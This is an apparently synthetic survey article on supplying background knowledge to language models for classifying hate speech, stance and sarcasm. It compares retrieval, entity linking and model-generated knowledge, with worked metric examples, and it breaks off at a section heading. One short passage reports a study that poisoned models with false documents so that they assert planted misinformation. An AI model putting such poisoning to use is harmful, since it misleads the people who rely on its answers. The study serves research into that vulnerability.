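# Supplying Background Knowledge to Language Models in Prompts, and Checking Generated Knowledge Before It Is Used

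## Why a label can depend on facts the text does not state

Text classification means giving each text in a collection one label from a fixed list: hateful or not, sarcastic or not, for or against a candidate. Any system that does this is a classifier. Language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word, now do much of this work, usually from a written instruction called a prompt. But many texts leave out the facts that decide which label fits.

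*Stance Detection* (Burnham, 2023), a guide for political scientists, reprints two tweets from a dataset about Donald Trump. One writer supposes that the Spanish-language broadcaster Univision is "Fair & Balanced". The other plans to watch Univision "so much more now". Burnham reads both tweets as support for the broadcaster, but the dataset labels the first as against Trump and the second as neutral. Apparently some annotators knew about Trump's dispute with Univision and others did not.

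That is a guess from the labels, since nobody asked the labellers. The tweets also differ in whether they mention Trump. The one marked "against" includes his account name, while the other doesn't mention him and stops mid-sentence after the word "against". Both come from SemEval-2016, a research competition whose Trump portion held 707 tweets, according to *Friends and Enemies of Clinton and Trump* (2017). In *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) describe how they built the portion on five other targets. They searched for tweets that ended in hashtags that indicated a stance, then deleted the hashtags so that classifiers could not use them. If the Trump tweets went through the same process, the missing last word may have been the one that named him. Either way, a classifier that knows about the dispute and answers "against" for both tweets gets one of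 them marked wrong.

### What the reader brings

Stance detection means working out from a text whether its author supports or opposes something. An earlier definition required only that a reader could infer the stance from the text. Burnham adds context to the definition, so that a text T entails a stance S for an author A if a person who reads T with context C in mind would infer that T supports S. This context comes from the document and from what the classifier knows, so the less the document states, the more the classifier has to supply.

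To see how much this matters, Burnham had human coders label 2,135 documents twice for approval of Trump. The two codings conflicted on 19.5% of the documents that named Trump and on 34.0% of those that did not. The missing name may not explain the whole gap, because every document without it was a tweet, and tweets may be harder to read than newsletters. The collection consisted of 1,135 tweets and 1,000 sentences from congressional newsletters, and Burnham had sampled the newsletter sentences because they contained the word "Trump".

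A cleaner test keeps the posts the same and changes what the annotators can see. Stefano Menini and colleagues did this in 2021 with posts from an existing dataset of abusive language. Showing annotators the surrounding conversation cut the share of posts they labelled abusive from 18% to 10%, according to *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (Brook and Markov, 2025). Conversation differs from background facts about the world, and many datasets contain only isolated posts, but the result shows that people's labels depend on C.

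Labels can still depend on C when annotators are told to use only the text. Mohammad and colleagues asked for labels based on the tweet alone, but also told annotators to count support for a target's allies or opponents as evidence. One of their examples calls Jeb Bush "the only sane candidate in this republican lineup". A reader can infer opposition to Trump from this if they know that Trump was in the lineup. Average agreement on stance was 73.1%. The researchers attributed some of the disagreement to annotators who may not have understood a tweet or its context, and they set aside the 28% of tweets on which fewer than 60% of annotators agreed. This made the dataset cleaner, but probably left too few of the cases where background matters most.

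### Knowledge gaps and their causes

Implicit knowledge consists of facts or shared understandings that a text relies on but does not state. A knowledge gap arises when a text requires such knowledge and the model lacks it, has it wrong or fails to use it. Such a gap can arise in four ways.

The model may never have learned the fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that, after its initial training, a model should invent answers at a rate no lower than the share of relevant facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A quarrel between a town councillor and a local newspaper is likely to be a fact that appears only once.

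A model may also have learned something false. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents. When questioned directly, the models gave the planted answer 95.8–100% of the time. Models trained on misleading Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires asserted that police had arrested people for arson.

Facts also change after training ends. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with positions whose holders change often, such as head of government and head coach. It calls an answer "obsolete-current" if the answer names the person who held the position when the training data ended but who has since been replaced.

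Finally, the model may have learned the fact but not use it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested whether models could complete a fact in its original Wikipedia passage, and then whether they could answer differently worded questions about it. Leading models had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without written-out reasoning. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) collected cases in which a model names a former office holder under an ordinary prompt but names the successor when the prompt mentions a time. *ViAdminShift* (2026) found the same problem in current models when it tested them on Vietnam's 2025 redrawing of its administrative map. For one group of abolished units, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer 89–100% of the time when the prompt carried no date, even though they had learned about the reform.

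The cause matters because it points to the remedy. A fact that the model never learned, or learned before it changed, has to come from outside. For an unused fact, a date in the prompt or some extra reasoning may be enough: in the tests by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. (Those tests used only facts that do not change, all from Wikipedia, so the 95–98% figure should not be carried over to last week's political row.)

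It is often hard to tell which cause produced an error. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on top of embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. They then examined the hateful tweets that their NV-Embed classifier had missed and attributed the errors to a lack of background knowledge. One tweet said that the "alt-lite" had collapsed and that events were proving the "alt-right" correct about nationalism. A reader has to know what the alt-right is to recognize the tweet as hateful. In a separate analysis by topic, the classifier also tended to label hateful posts about the American right and alt-right as harmless.

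Missing knowledge is a plausible diagnosis, but the researchers based it on reading examples. They did not test it by adding an explanation of the alt-right to the classifier's input and running it again. NV-Embed is also adapted from Mistral 7B, a general language model whose training data almost certainly included the term many times. The classifier may have had the knowledge but not used it, or it may have learned too little from its training examples about which mentions of the alt-right count as hateful.

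### Four kinds of background

A background statement is a sentence of outside information added to the model's input to help it interpret a text. Some of these statements can be checked more fully than others.

Some of these facts are about who a person is, for instance that Trump and Jeb Bush were rivals for the same nomination. Others are about what happened, such as the dispute with Univision. Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic (2025), in *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages*, supplied both kinds when they tested four models on comments under YouTube and TikTok videos. For each video, they wrote a short note on its content and the people in it. With the note, all four models caught more of the toxic comments (GPT-4.1 went from 58% to 69%) but also flagged more harmless ones. There are records of identities and events, so a checker with enough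 time can usually find out whether a statement about them is true.

Coded terms are harder. A dogwhistle is an expression with an ordinary meaning for most people and a second, often hateful one for a small group. To many listeners "cosmopolitan" means worldly; to some it means Jewish. In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) compiled a glossary of 340 such terms, each with an explanation from a source that a checker can look up. A checker can use the glossary to confirm that a term has a coded meaning, but not that a particular writer intended it, and people use dogwhistles largely because they can deny that intent. For *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) searched Reddit and the records of the US Congress for the glossary's terms and got about 7 million passages. In these, "soy" might be an insult to a man's masculinity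 or the name of a bean, and the search could not separate the two. Meanings also shift. The name Willie Horton worked as a racial dogwhistle in the 1988 presidential campaign but stopped working soon after critics called it out.

The remaining statements are about what the author implies, and no record can settle those. *Latent Hatred* (2021), a dataset of tweets from hate groups, pairs indirect hateful posts with a written version of the implied message. In one example, which *Leveraging World Knowledge in Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2022) discusses, the post is "we're growing extremely fast" and the implied message is that larger white supremacist events will follow. That is a reasonable interpretation, not an established fact, and supplying it comes close to giving the classifier its answer. Burnham's opening example is also open to doubt. "Fair & Balanced" was the slogan of Fox News,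 so the writer may have been mocking Univision, in which case the tweet does not support the broadcaster.

### Notation and scoring

A classifier estimates p(y | x), the probability of label y given text x. When someone adds background k to the input, the estimate becomes p(y | x, k). Adding k at the time of use, without retraining the model, is called knowledge injection. For the Univision tweet labelled neutral, y can be "for", "against" or "neutral", and k might be "Trump is in a public dispute with Univision". If the injection works as intended, p(against | x, k) is higher than p(against | x).

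The notation does not require k to be true, and a false k can also change the probabilities. Even without k, the label does not depend on the text alone, because p(y | x) already draws on the model's parametric knowledge, meaning whatever it can recall from training.

To find out whether k helps, researchers compare the classifier's labels with human ones, and the score they most often report is macro F1. Suppose that 20 of 100 posts are hateful. A classifier flags 15 posts, 12 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that really are hateful, is 12/15 = 0.80. Its recall, the share of hateful posts that it catches, is 12/20 = 0.60. F1 combines the two in a way that punishes a low value of either:

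F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.80 × 0.60 / 1.40 ≈ 0.69

The same calculation for the label "not hateful" gives 0.93, because the classifier labels 85 posts harmless and is right about 77 of them. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two scores, 0.81. Now suppose background knowledge helps the classifier catch four more hateful posts but also leads it to flag four more harmless ones.

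| Classifier | F1, hateful | F1, not hateful | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 89% |
| Text plus background | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 89% |
| "Not hateful" every time | 0 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 80% |

Accuracy, the share of all posts labeled correctly, does not reflect the change, and it can be high for a classifier that gives every post the common label. Macro F1 avoids both problems because it gives the rarer label as much weight as the common one. However, as *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) points out, it does not distinguish between missed cases and false alarms for a given label. A moderator who minds wrongly removing a post more than missing one would need to see precision and recall separately. Opitz and Burst (2019) warn in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that some papers use the same name for a second formula, which averages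 precision and recall across labels before combining them. The two results can differ by as much as 0.5, and Opitz and Burst recommend the version shown here.

Papers often multiply macro F1 by 100 and report it in points. Cheremetiev and colleagues gave BERTweet, an older and smaller classifier, background that a language model had written about each tweet, and its macro F1 rose from 77.06 to 77.34 points. This 0.28-point gain could easily be noise, because BERTweet's scores without background had a standard deviation of 0.63 points across training runs.

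### Where the labels go, and four positions

Platforms use classifiers of this kind in moderation. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) examined Bluesky, a social network where people and AI systems share moderation, and found that harmful posts still got through. Only 2.7% of a random sample of posts were unsafe, and accuracy is a poor guide when the classes are that unbalanced. Social scientists use classifiers to measure opinion and hostility in collections too large to read. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026), which used a language model to find antisemitic posts after the October 7 attacks, argues that experts should stay involved, partly because antisemitic meaning depends on context. Developers also use automatic labels to select training data for new models, so a new model learns from any dogwhistle the filter misses. *Beyond the pale* (2026)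 assesses how much extremist speech such data contains.

Researchers have taken four positions on what to do about facts that the text leaves out:

- Retrieve them from an outside source, as *Leveraging World Knowledge in Implicit Hate Speech Detection* does by entity linking, which matches each name in a tweet to an entry in a reference source, here Wikipedia.
- Have a language model write them from its own parametric knowledge, as Brook and Markov do for each post and as others do in generated knowledge prompting.
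- Let a model write them, but have a person approve, correct or reject each statement before the classifier sees it.
- Leave them out and label only what the text supports, a standard that Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, call evidential validity.

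## The case for retrieving facts from outside sources

A language model's information about a politician ends when its training does, and nobody can inspect the model to find the source of a claim. A Wikipedia page has footnotes and a dated record of every edit. It is also much easier to correct than a model. If the page still lists a minister who resigned last month, anyone can fix it, and a classifier that fetches the page afterwards will get the right name.

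The case for retrieved knowledge (background statements from an outside source) is strongest when the subject is someone the model learned little about in training, such as a town councillor, because no prompt can elicit a fact the model never learned. People can also check a retrieved statement against its source. If a platform removes a post partly because of a background statement, it can show the post's author the statement and the page it came from, and the author can object that the page is about someone else.

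### From a name to a background statement

Retrieval can return a page about the wrong person, because getting from a name to a description takes several steps. In *Leveraging World Knowledge in Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, Jessica Lin used an entity linking program called the Radboud Entity Linker. It picks out mentions, which are words in a tweet that seem to name something, and gives each one a confidence score for being a name. It then finds the Wikipedia entry that fits each mention best and gives that match a second score, for disambiguation. Lin discarded mentions that scored below 0.4 and matches that scored below 0.2. For each remaining match, Lin cut the summary at the top of the Wikipedia page to two sentences and added it to the end of the tweet.

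One tweet in the dataset advertises an interview with "robert spencer" about "the complete infidel's guide to iran!" The linker gave the name a mention score of 0.96, indicating very high confidence that it referred to someone. Its best match was Robert B. Spencer, an American author and blogger who opposes Islam, but the disambiguation score, which measures confidence in that match, was only 0.38. The match was correct, since Spencer wrote a book with that title.

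It survived because 0.38 is above 0.2. But Wikipedia has several other Robert Spencers, including an American painter and a 17th-century Earl of Sunderland. If the linker had returned the painter with the same score, he would also have passed the cut-offs, and the classifier would have treated the tweet as an advertisement for an interview with an artist. Raising the second cut-off to 0.4 would block that mistake but would also remove the correct match. Lin tried several values and chose a pair that kept most mentions without letting in too many bad matches. But no cut-off can separate a right match from a wrong one with the same score, and low scores are most likely for common names.

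Shortening the page can also remove the fact that matters. *From Detection to Explanation* (Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues, 2025) gives the opening of Wikipedia's page on Pepe the Frog as an example of background. The opening describes a green cartoon frog from a 2005 comic that became an internet meme. It leaves out that white nationalists later adopted Pepe as a symbol, so a classifier given only those lines would not receive that information.

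The linker can be out of date even when the source is live. Lin used a version of the Radboud linker whose entries came from a July 2019 copy of Wikipedia, so it would have no entry for someone who became famous in 2020, however good their Wikipedia page was.

### Better at finding hate than at sorting it

Lin trained a small neural network on tweets from *Latent Hatred*, once with the descriptions and once without. In the first task, the network had to separate hateful tweets from harmless ones, and the descriptions raised macro F1 from 65% to 75%. Lin calls this "explicit hate speech classification", which understates the result, because most of the gain probably came from implicit hate. Of the 6,358 hateful tweets in the collection, 5,791 were implicit, and the 52% score that Lin reports for always answering "hateful" is consistent with a test that included all of them. *Latent Hatred*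 reports a classifier that used facts from the database Wikidata. It had a lower macro F1 of 70% but a slightly higher accuracy, 77% against Lin's 75%.

In the second task, the network sorted the implicit hate into six types: white grievance, incitement, inferiority, irony, stereotypes and threats. The descriptions lowered macro F1 from 52% to 41%. Scores fell for every type, and irony, already the hardest, dropped from 33% to 20%.

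A description of a Klan leader helps show that a tweet has something to do with white supremacy, but it helps little in telling whether the tweet threatens, recruits or jokes. The drop may also have a technical cause. Lin's system averaged all the words in the tweet and its description into a single list of numbers, so a long description could drown out a short tweet. Lin suspected that simply joining the two texts was too crude. A later replication found that entity linking lowered scores, so the 10-point gain on the first task should count as preliminary.

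Lin's examples are more informative than the averages. Lin used LIME, a technique that estimates how much each word contributed to the classifier's choice of label.

One tweet says that someone "refuses to denounce dr.david duke!" and adds two pro-Trump hashtags. The description identifies David Duke as a former Grand Wizard of the Ku Klux Klan, and the network correctly labeled the tweet "white grievance". But the hashtags had also pushed the network toward that label, and Lin concluded that the description played only "a supporting role".

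In the Charlottesville case, a linking error changed the label. The writer of the tweet says that Charlottesville "was just the beginning", meaning the white supremacist rally there in August 2017. The linker supplied a description of the city, including its population of 46,597, and the network labelled the tweet a threat. When Lin replaced this by hand with a description of the rally, the network switched to "incitement", the label in the dataset. The linker had matched the name to the right city, but the writer was using it to refer to the rally.

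Nicknames cause a different failure. In a tweet that calls "bernie bros" entitled white males, the linker missed the nickname and matched "white males" to a page about white people as a racial category. The network labelled the tweet harmless. With the correct page, which explains that the term refers to supporters of Senator Bernie Sanders, the network labelled the tweet as hate, matching the dataset's label. But that page also describes the term as "pejorative" and mentions criticism of "crude and sexist attacks". This comes close to label leakage, in which the background reveals the label or contains an argument for it, instead of informing the decision.

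Both corrections show that better linking can fix a wrong label, but not how often it would, because Lin picked wrong answers at random, repaired some of them and reported individual cases without a count. In other cases, a correct link did not help. One tweet blamed poor attendance at Atlanta Hawks games on black crowds making white Southerners uncomfortable. The linker correctly supplied a description of the basketball team, its league and its arena, none of which is relevant to the insult. Another tweet promoted a "white privilege conference". The description repeated the phrase "white privilege" several times, and the network labeled the tweet "white grievance" when the dataset's answer was "incitement".

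The wording of a source can also change while a classifier relies on it. Lin's paper quotes the opening of Duke's Wikipedia page twice, and the page calls Duke a white supremacist in one quotation and a white nationalist in the other. Wikipedia keeps old versions of its pages, so a researcher can trace such a difference, but only if somebody recorded which version the classifier received.

Lin's network could learn how to use a description by training on thousands of labelled tweets, but a prompted language model usually gets no such training. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested three older open models by adding linked background to the prompt and leaving everything else unchanged. The background came from Wikidata, from ConceptNet, which describes everyday things, and from KnowledJe, a glossary of slurs and their histories. The models had to classify each post as implicit hate, explicit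 hate or no hate. Macro F1 rose from 25.5 to 30.2 points for FLAN-T5 and from 28.4 to 32.7 for mT0, but only from 25.9 to 26.4 for FLAN-Alpaca. These scores are still low, not far above random guessing among three labels. The slur glossary was associated with the largest average improvement, even though it matched fewer than 10% of the posts. A precise explanation of a coded word seems to help more than a lot of general information.

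Adding background during both training and testing also helped when Di Bonaventura and colleagues trained Llama 2 on the same task, raising its macro F1 from 50.5 to 56.7. The background made almost no difference on a second dataset, where the labels depended on how offensive a post was (68.6 without it and 68.2 with it).

### Wikipedia pages about the target of a stance

Stance detection avoids some of the linking problem, because the researcher already knows the target. To judge whether tweets support Joe Biden, the researcher can choose his Wikipedia page once and use it for every tweet. He, Mokhberian and Lerman (2022), in *Infusing Knowledge from Wikipedia to Enhance Stance Detection*, did this for three politicians and four pandemic topics. For a third dataset, VAST, which has about 6,000 topics from *New York Times* comment debates, they took the first page that Wikipedia's search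 returned. They trained classifiers based on BERT, a small language model from 2018, with and without the page summaries.

| What the classifier had trained on | Macro F1 without Wikipedia | Macro F1 with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets about the same politician | 82.1 | 82.8 |
| Tweets about the same pandemic topic | 83.0 | 84.4 |
| Tweets about a different politician | 62.5 | 68.3 |
| Comments on other topics (VAST) | 70.1 | 75.3 |

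The Wikipedia page helped more when the classifier had less training data on the target. The largest gain came from training on tweets about Trump and testing on tweets about Biden, where macro F1 rose from 52.2 to 68.3. VAST includes cryptic topics such as "b-12" (the vitamin) and "2big2fail", and about 200 topics had no Wikipedia page. These results are the best support for the claim that retrieval matters most when a model has little knowledge of the subject. They don't directly cover the town councillor, who probably has no Wikipedia page, or current language models, which have far more knowledge of the world than BERT.

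A page about the target may also lack the fact that a particular post depends on. Li, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Stance Detection on Social Media with Background Knowledge*, give an example in which the target is Brazil's World Cup and a commenter says that only the 15 countries with the highest income per person should host the tournament. A reader needs to know that Brazil ranks below 15th to recognize the comment as opposition, and the summary of a page about the tournament is unlikely to mention its rank.

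Their method therefore starts with ten Wikipedia pages per target and splits them into sections of about 400 words. Each section gets a score with two parts:

score = match with the words of the post + match with the words typical of the post's topic

The second part lets a section about national income match a post that never uses those words. ChatGPT then reads each section that scores above 0.02 and either summarizes what is relevant to the post or answers "None". In a separate step, ChatGPT rewrites the post to spell out abbreviations, hashtags and nicknames, such as "POTUS" for the president. This addresses the "bernie bros" problem, but the meanings come from the model's memory rather than from Wikipedia.

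On VAST, the full method raised ChatGPT's macro F1 from 62.3 to 67.0. Wikipedia without the rewriting reached 66.8, and rewriting without Wikipedia reached 65.2. On tweets about Trump, Biden and Sanders, the full method scored 83.2 and plain ChatGPT 83.1, while Wikipedia alone scored 81.3 and rewriting alone 80.7. Li and colleagues took the plain ChatGPT scores from another paper, so small differences may come from the setup. But the contrast fits the earlier pattern, since background helped with VAST's thousands of miscellaneous topics and made almost no improvement for three very famous politicians.

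One of their examples raises the problem of slant. A tweet with hashtags for Trump and COVID-19 reads, "How is that hoax working out for you?" The background that ChatGPT extracted from Wikipedia says that Trump often made "propagandistic and false statements" during the outbreak. That may be a fair summary of the page, but it resembles an argument for "against", one of the two labels the classifier has to choose between. Three evaluators checked a sample of the method's output and judged 96% of the background relevant, but they were not asked to judge whether it was neutral. He and colleagues had already warned that Wikipedia pages can contain opinions about the target.

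Nguyen and Kim (2025), in *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?*, found that prompted language models are vulnerable to this. They tested eight models on three datasets, with and without Wikipedia text about the target. For two of the datasets, they reused the text that He and colleagues had collected. Adding the text lowered accuracy in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, and lowered macro F1 in 20, by as much as 15.7 points. When Nguyen and Kim gave the same text to He and colleagues' trained classifier, its scores rose slightly on those two datasets.

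(The four cases in which macro F1 rose are all from the dataset on politicians, and may be an artefact. That dataset has only two labels, "for" and "against". If a model answers "none" even once, a third label with an F1 of zero can enter the average. This would explain how one model had an accuracy of 81.7% and a macro F1 of only 54.2. Accuracy is probably the better guide here.)

To find out why scores fell, Nguyen and Kim asked each of four models what stance the background took. They then compared how often the model assigned that stance to tweets with and without the background. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the labels shifted towards the background's stance. Those shifts produced more wrong labels than right ones. Prompts that asked the models to reason step by step, and to use the information without adopting its stance, did not fix the problem. Web search results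 were no safer than Wikipedia and lowered macro F1 by up to 18.3 points.

This is strong evidence against pasting an encyclopedia page about the target into every prompt, but weaker evidence against retrieving a fact because a post needs it. Every tweet about Biden came with the same passage about him, and the models could already identify him, so the passage could add slant but not much knowledge. The models were also small or old by current standards. The largest open one, Qwen2.5-32B, lost between 0.8 and 3.2 points of accuracy with Wikipedia text, while the smallest Llama model lost between 2.4 and 12.6. Current models may lose even less, but Nguyen and Kim's results give no reason to expect them to gain.

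### Similarity search and knowledge graphs

Entity linking needs a name to start from, and many posts do not contain one. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs only a collection of passages. An embedding model turns the post and each passage into lists of numbers, called vectors. The system then ranks the passages by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the post's vector. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

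cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

It equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The highest-ranked passages go into the prompt.

A retrieved passage can resemble a post without explaining it. In *Enhancing LLM-based Hatred and Toxicity Detection with Meta-Toxic Knowledge Graph*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a hateful post that presents shooting people at random as a calculation about racial proportions. Their RAG system, which searched a collection of labelled posts, returned two more posts full of racial statistics, and the language model still called the original post a statistical observation.

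A knowledge graph stores facts in a more compact form, as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (David Duke, led, Ku Klux Klan). KAPING, a 2023 method for answering questions, finds the entities in a question, collects the triples attached to them, ranks these by similarity to the question and adds the highest-ranked ones to the prompt as plain text. The background stays short, and a checker can verify each triple separately.

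MetaTox uses the same kind of prompt with a very different graph. Zhao and colleagues gave a language model posts that people had labelled toxic and asked it to explain why each was toxic. The model then turned the explanations into triples, such as (white lives matter, is against, black lives matter). MetaTox finds the entities in a new post, maps them to the nearest points in the graph, follows the shortest paths between those points and keeps the triples most similar to the post. The graph therefore records what people tend to say about groups in hateful posts, and contains no biographies of the people mentioned in them.

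The results below are for one model, Qwen2.5-14B, on the *Latent Hatred* data. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many toxic posts the model caught, but we can calculate the number from their figures for accuracy, macro F1 and false alarms.

| Added to the prompt | Harmless posts flagged | Toxic posts caught (calculated) | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | about 90% | 66.3 |
| Two similar posts (RAG) | 43% | about 83% | 66.7 |
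| Triples (MetaTox) | 12% | about 51% | 70.0 |

MetaTox made the model much less likely to flag posts as toxic, which matters if a platform wants to avoid removing harmless posts, but the model also missed about half of the toxic ones. Part of the change probably comes from the prompt's wording rather than the retrieved knowledge. When MetaTox finds no relevant triples, its prompt includes a statement that the post is more likely to be harmless. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the model's label for a post that says to forget "this white nationalist mess" changes from toxic to harmless for this reason alone.

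The graph carried over well to new data. When Zhao and colleagues built it from a different dataset, macro F1 on *Latent Hatred* stayed at 69.4, while RAG with the same change of source dropped to 63.3, below the score with no background. The accuracy of a BERT classifier trained on the other dataset fell from 78.7% to 40.4%. This supports the argument that an outside store of knowledge is easier to reuse than a trained classifier. However, the graph's contents need checking, because five annotators accepted only 82–89% of the triples they sampled, and they checked whether the triples had hateful content in the right format, not whether they were true.

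People can build such a graph instead. In *Unveiling Stereotypes*, Cuccarini, Draetta and colleagues based theirs on stereotypes that human annotators had identified in Italian tweets. To explain a new tweet, their system looks up the group the tweet attacks and adds up to 20 recorded stereotypes about that group to the prompt. In their test, the researchers supplied the correct group from the dataset so that matching errors wouldn't affect the results. A deployed system would have to identify the group itself.

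### Letting the model decide when to search

All of these methods fetch background whether or not the model needs it. A model that can search the web could look things up only when it is unsure, and could find last week's news or a local paper's story about a councillor.

In *CAF-I*, Liu, Zhou and Hu (2025) describe a system for detecting irony that works this way. GPT-4o plays several roles, one of which is to study the context of a post. In this role, the model lists the people and events mentioned, judges whether the post is ambiguous or concerns something unfamiliar, and if so writes a search query. It then uses a summary of the results to judge whether the post is ironic. Two other roles examine the meaning and the rhetoric, all three revise their answers after seeing the others', and a majority decides.

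Across four datasets, CAF-I averaged a macro F1 of 76.3, compared with 67.8 for GPT-4o with a simple prompt. How much of this gain came from searching is unknown. Scores fell when Liu and colleagues removed the whole context role in one test, but this removed both the search and the analysis of the post. Extra rounds of discussion could account for most of the gain.

Two of the same researchers took a different approach in *RAM-SD* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It retrieves the three sarcastic and three sincere posts most similar to the new one from a labelled collection, and has GPT-4o explain each label before judging the new post. One role still supplies facts about people and events, but from the model's memory rather than a web search. Unlike the CAF-I paper, this one reports scores without retrieval. Average macro F1 was 75.1 without the similar posts and 77.7 with them. The gain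 was 6.2 points on tweets, but there was none on dialogue from television shows, where sarcasm often depends on the characters' relationships. That makes sense, because the retrieved examples show how annotators treat a certain kind of remark, not who the characters are.

*Nek Minit* (Singh, Srirag and Joshi, 2025) provides a clearer test of live search. It gave Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model, access to the search engine DuckDuckGo and asked it to judge whether a post was sarcastic, or to answer that it needed more context. Accuracy rose from 59% to 85% on Indian English posts, but only from 70% to 74% on Australian posts. On American posts, where the model had been almost perfect, accuracy fell from 97% to 93%. Outside information again helped most where the model had the least background knowledge, and did some harm where it already had enough.

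In the Indian results, the model asked for more context on 43 of 150 posts without search and on only 4 with it. The number of posts it wrongly called sincere stayed at 18.

Every post in the test was sarcastic, though, so a model could improve its score by answering "sarcastic" more often, and false alarms could not be counted. Singh and colleagues also tried a prompt without search that led the model through five steps of reasoning about what the writer meant. It did better than search on all three sets of posts, scoring 91% on the Indian posts, 94% on the Australian and 100% on the American. The model apparently already had enough knowledge for at least some of these posts and needed help using it.

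## The case for asking the model to write the background

Some posts allude to something without naming it, such as the comment "The Atlantic is actually a big cup of bubble tea," which Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*. The only things to look up are an ocean and a drink with dark tapioca pearls in it, and an encyclopedia page about either would not make sense of the comment. Wang and colleagues read it as an allusion to events such as slave traders throwing enslaved people overboard. A system can reach that reading only by considering the whole sentence, as a language model does when someone asks it to explain a post.

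Generated knowledge is background that a language model writes from what it learned in training. The main argument for it is that a model can use the rest of a post to work out who a name refers to and which facts about that person matter, whereas an entity linker looks up names one at a time. Brook and Markov compare the two on an all-lower-case tweet about a report that "trump" sought visas for at least 1,100 foreign workers. The Radboud linker supplied a description of trump cards. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, identified Donald Trump, named the visa program and added that his use of it was controversial because of his rhetoric on immigration.

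Generated knowledge also needs no database. When Brook and Markov ran the entity linker on all 21,480 tweets in *Latent Hatred*, it found an entity in only 45% of them. In a sample of 100 tweets, 18 of its 79 links were wrong, and it missed another 28 names. A prompted model will write something about every post, though what it writes may be false.

Third, a model may fail to use a fact it has learned. Writing the fact into the prompt makes it available to the classifier, even if the classifier is the same model that wrote it. In an early test on questions about everyday numbers, GPT-3 scored 9 percentage points higher when given statements it had written. Asking the model for background can't help with facts it never learned.

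### Generated knowledge prompting

That early test comes from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, the paper that gave the approach its name. Their method has two steps. First, a generator model G receives a question q and writes M statements about it:

K_q = {k₁, …, k_M}, with each k_m sampled from p_G(k | q)

Here p_G(k | q) is the probability that the generator writes statement k after seeing question q. The statements vary because they are sampled at random. Liu and colleagues usually drew 20 per question from GPT-3 and discarded repeats. The prompt contained five human-written examples, each of which had to help with a question without answering it. For a question about how many wings penguins have, "Birds have two wings. Penguin is a kind of bird" was a good example, and "Penguins have two wings" was a poor one.

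Second, an inference model I answers the question once on its own (q₀) and once with each statement in front of it (q₁ to q_M). The score of an answer a is the highest probability it receives in any of these runs, and the answer with the highest score wins:

score(a) = max p_I(a | q_m), over m = 0, 1, …, M

One question was how many shells clams have. Without help, T5, an older Google model, gave "no" a probability of 0.37 and the correct answer, "two", 0.18. Putting one of GPT-3's statements, "Clams have a bivalve shell", before the question raised the probability of "two" to 0.89. This was the highest probability any answer received in any run, so the method chose "two".

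The rule picks the most confident answer, whether or not the statement behind it is true. If GPT-3 had also written "Clams have one shell", and this had raised "one" to 0.95, the method would have answered "one". Even so, taking the maximum scored 58.3% on a set of school science questions, against 56.3% for adding up the probabilities from all the runs and 55.9% for multiplying them. Taking the maximum probably did better because many of the 20 statements are of little use, and combining all of them dilutes the good ones.

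The gains were large for 2021. The table shows accuracy on three benchmarks, with retrieved knowledge for comparison.

| Benchmark | No added knowledge | Generated knowledge | Retrieved knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday numbers (NumerSense) | 64.1% | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| True-or-false statements (CommonsenseQA 2.0) | 70.2% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| School science (QASC, development set) | 81.8% | 84.0% | 90.1% |

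Generated knowledge helped much more than retrieved knowledge where the available databases suited the questions poorly, and about as much as Google search results on the true-or-false statements. The comparison on science questions favors retrieval, because the "retrieved" facts are the ones the question writers had started from. On a fourth benchmark, generated knowledge barely changed the best model's accuracy (85.2% to 85.3%), and random sentences from GPT-3 did just as well. Larger generators helped more on the number questions, where the largest GPT-3 raised accuracy by 10.5 points, a much smaller version raised it by 5.0, and the two smallest made no significant difference.

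Two experts then rated up to 50 statements from each of two benchmarks. They judged 83% of the statements factually correct, 72% helpful and 13% harmful. The sample contained only statements that the method had relied on and that had changed an answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so these figures do not measure how often GPT-3 was right in general. Of the statements that misled the model and that the experts called harmful, 86% were false. But the experts considered 21% of all the misleading statements helpful, so a statement can look useful to a person and still mislead a model.

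Researchers have also used model-written background to label the stance of posts, even though the label often depends on what a post's author meant rather than on facts anyone can look up, such as those about clams. *MSME* (2025), a paper on stance detection, lists several systems that do this, including Stance Reasoner (2024), which reasons from the background to a stance.

### Hiding the task from the writer

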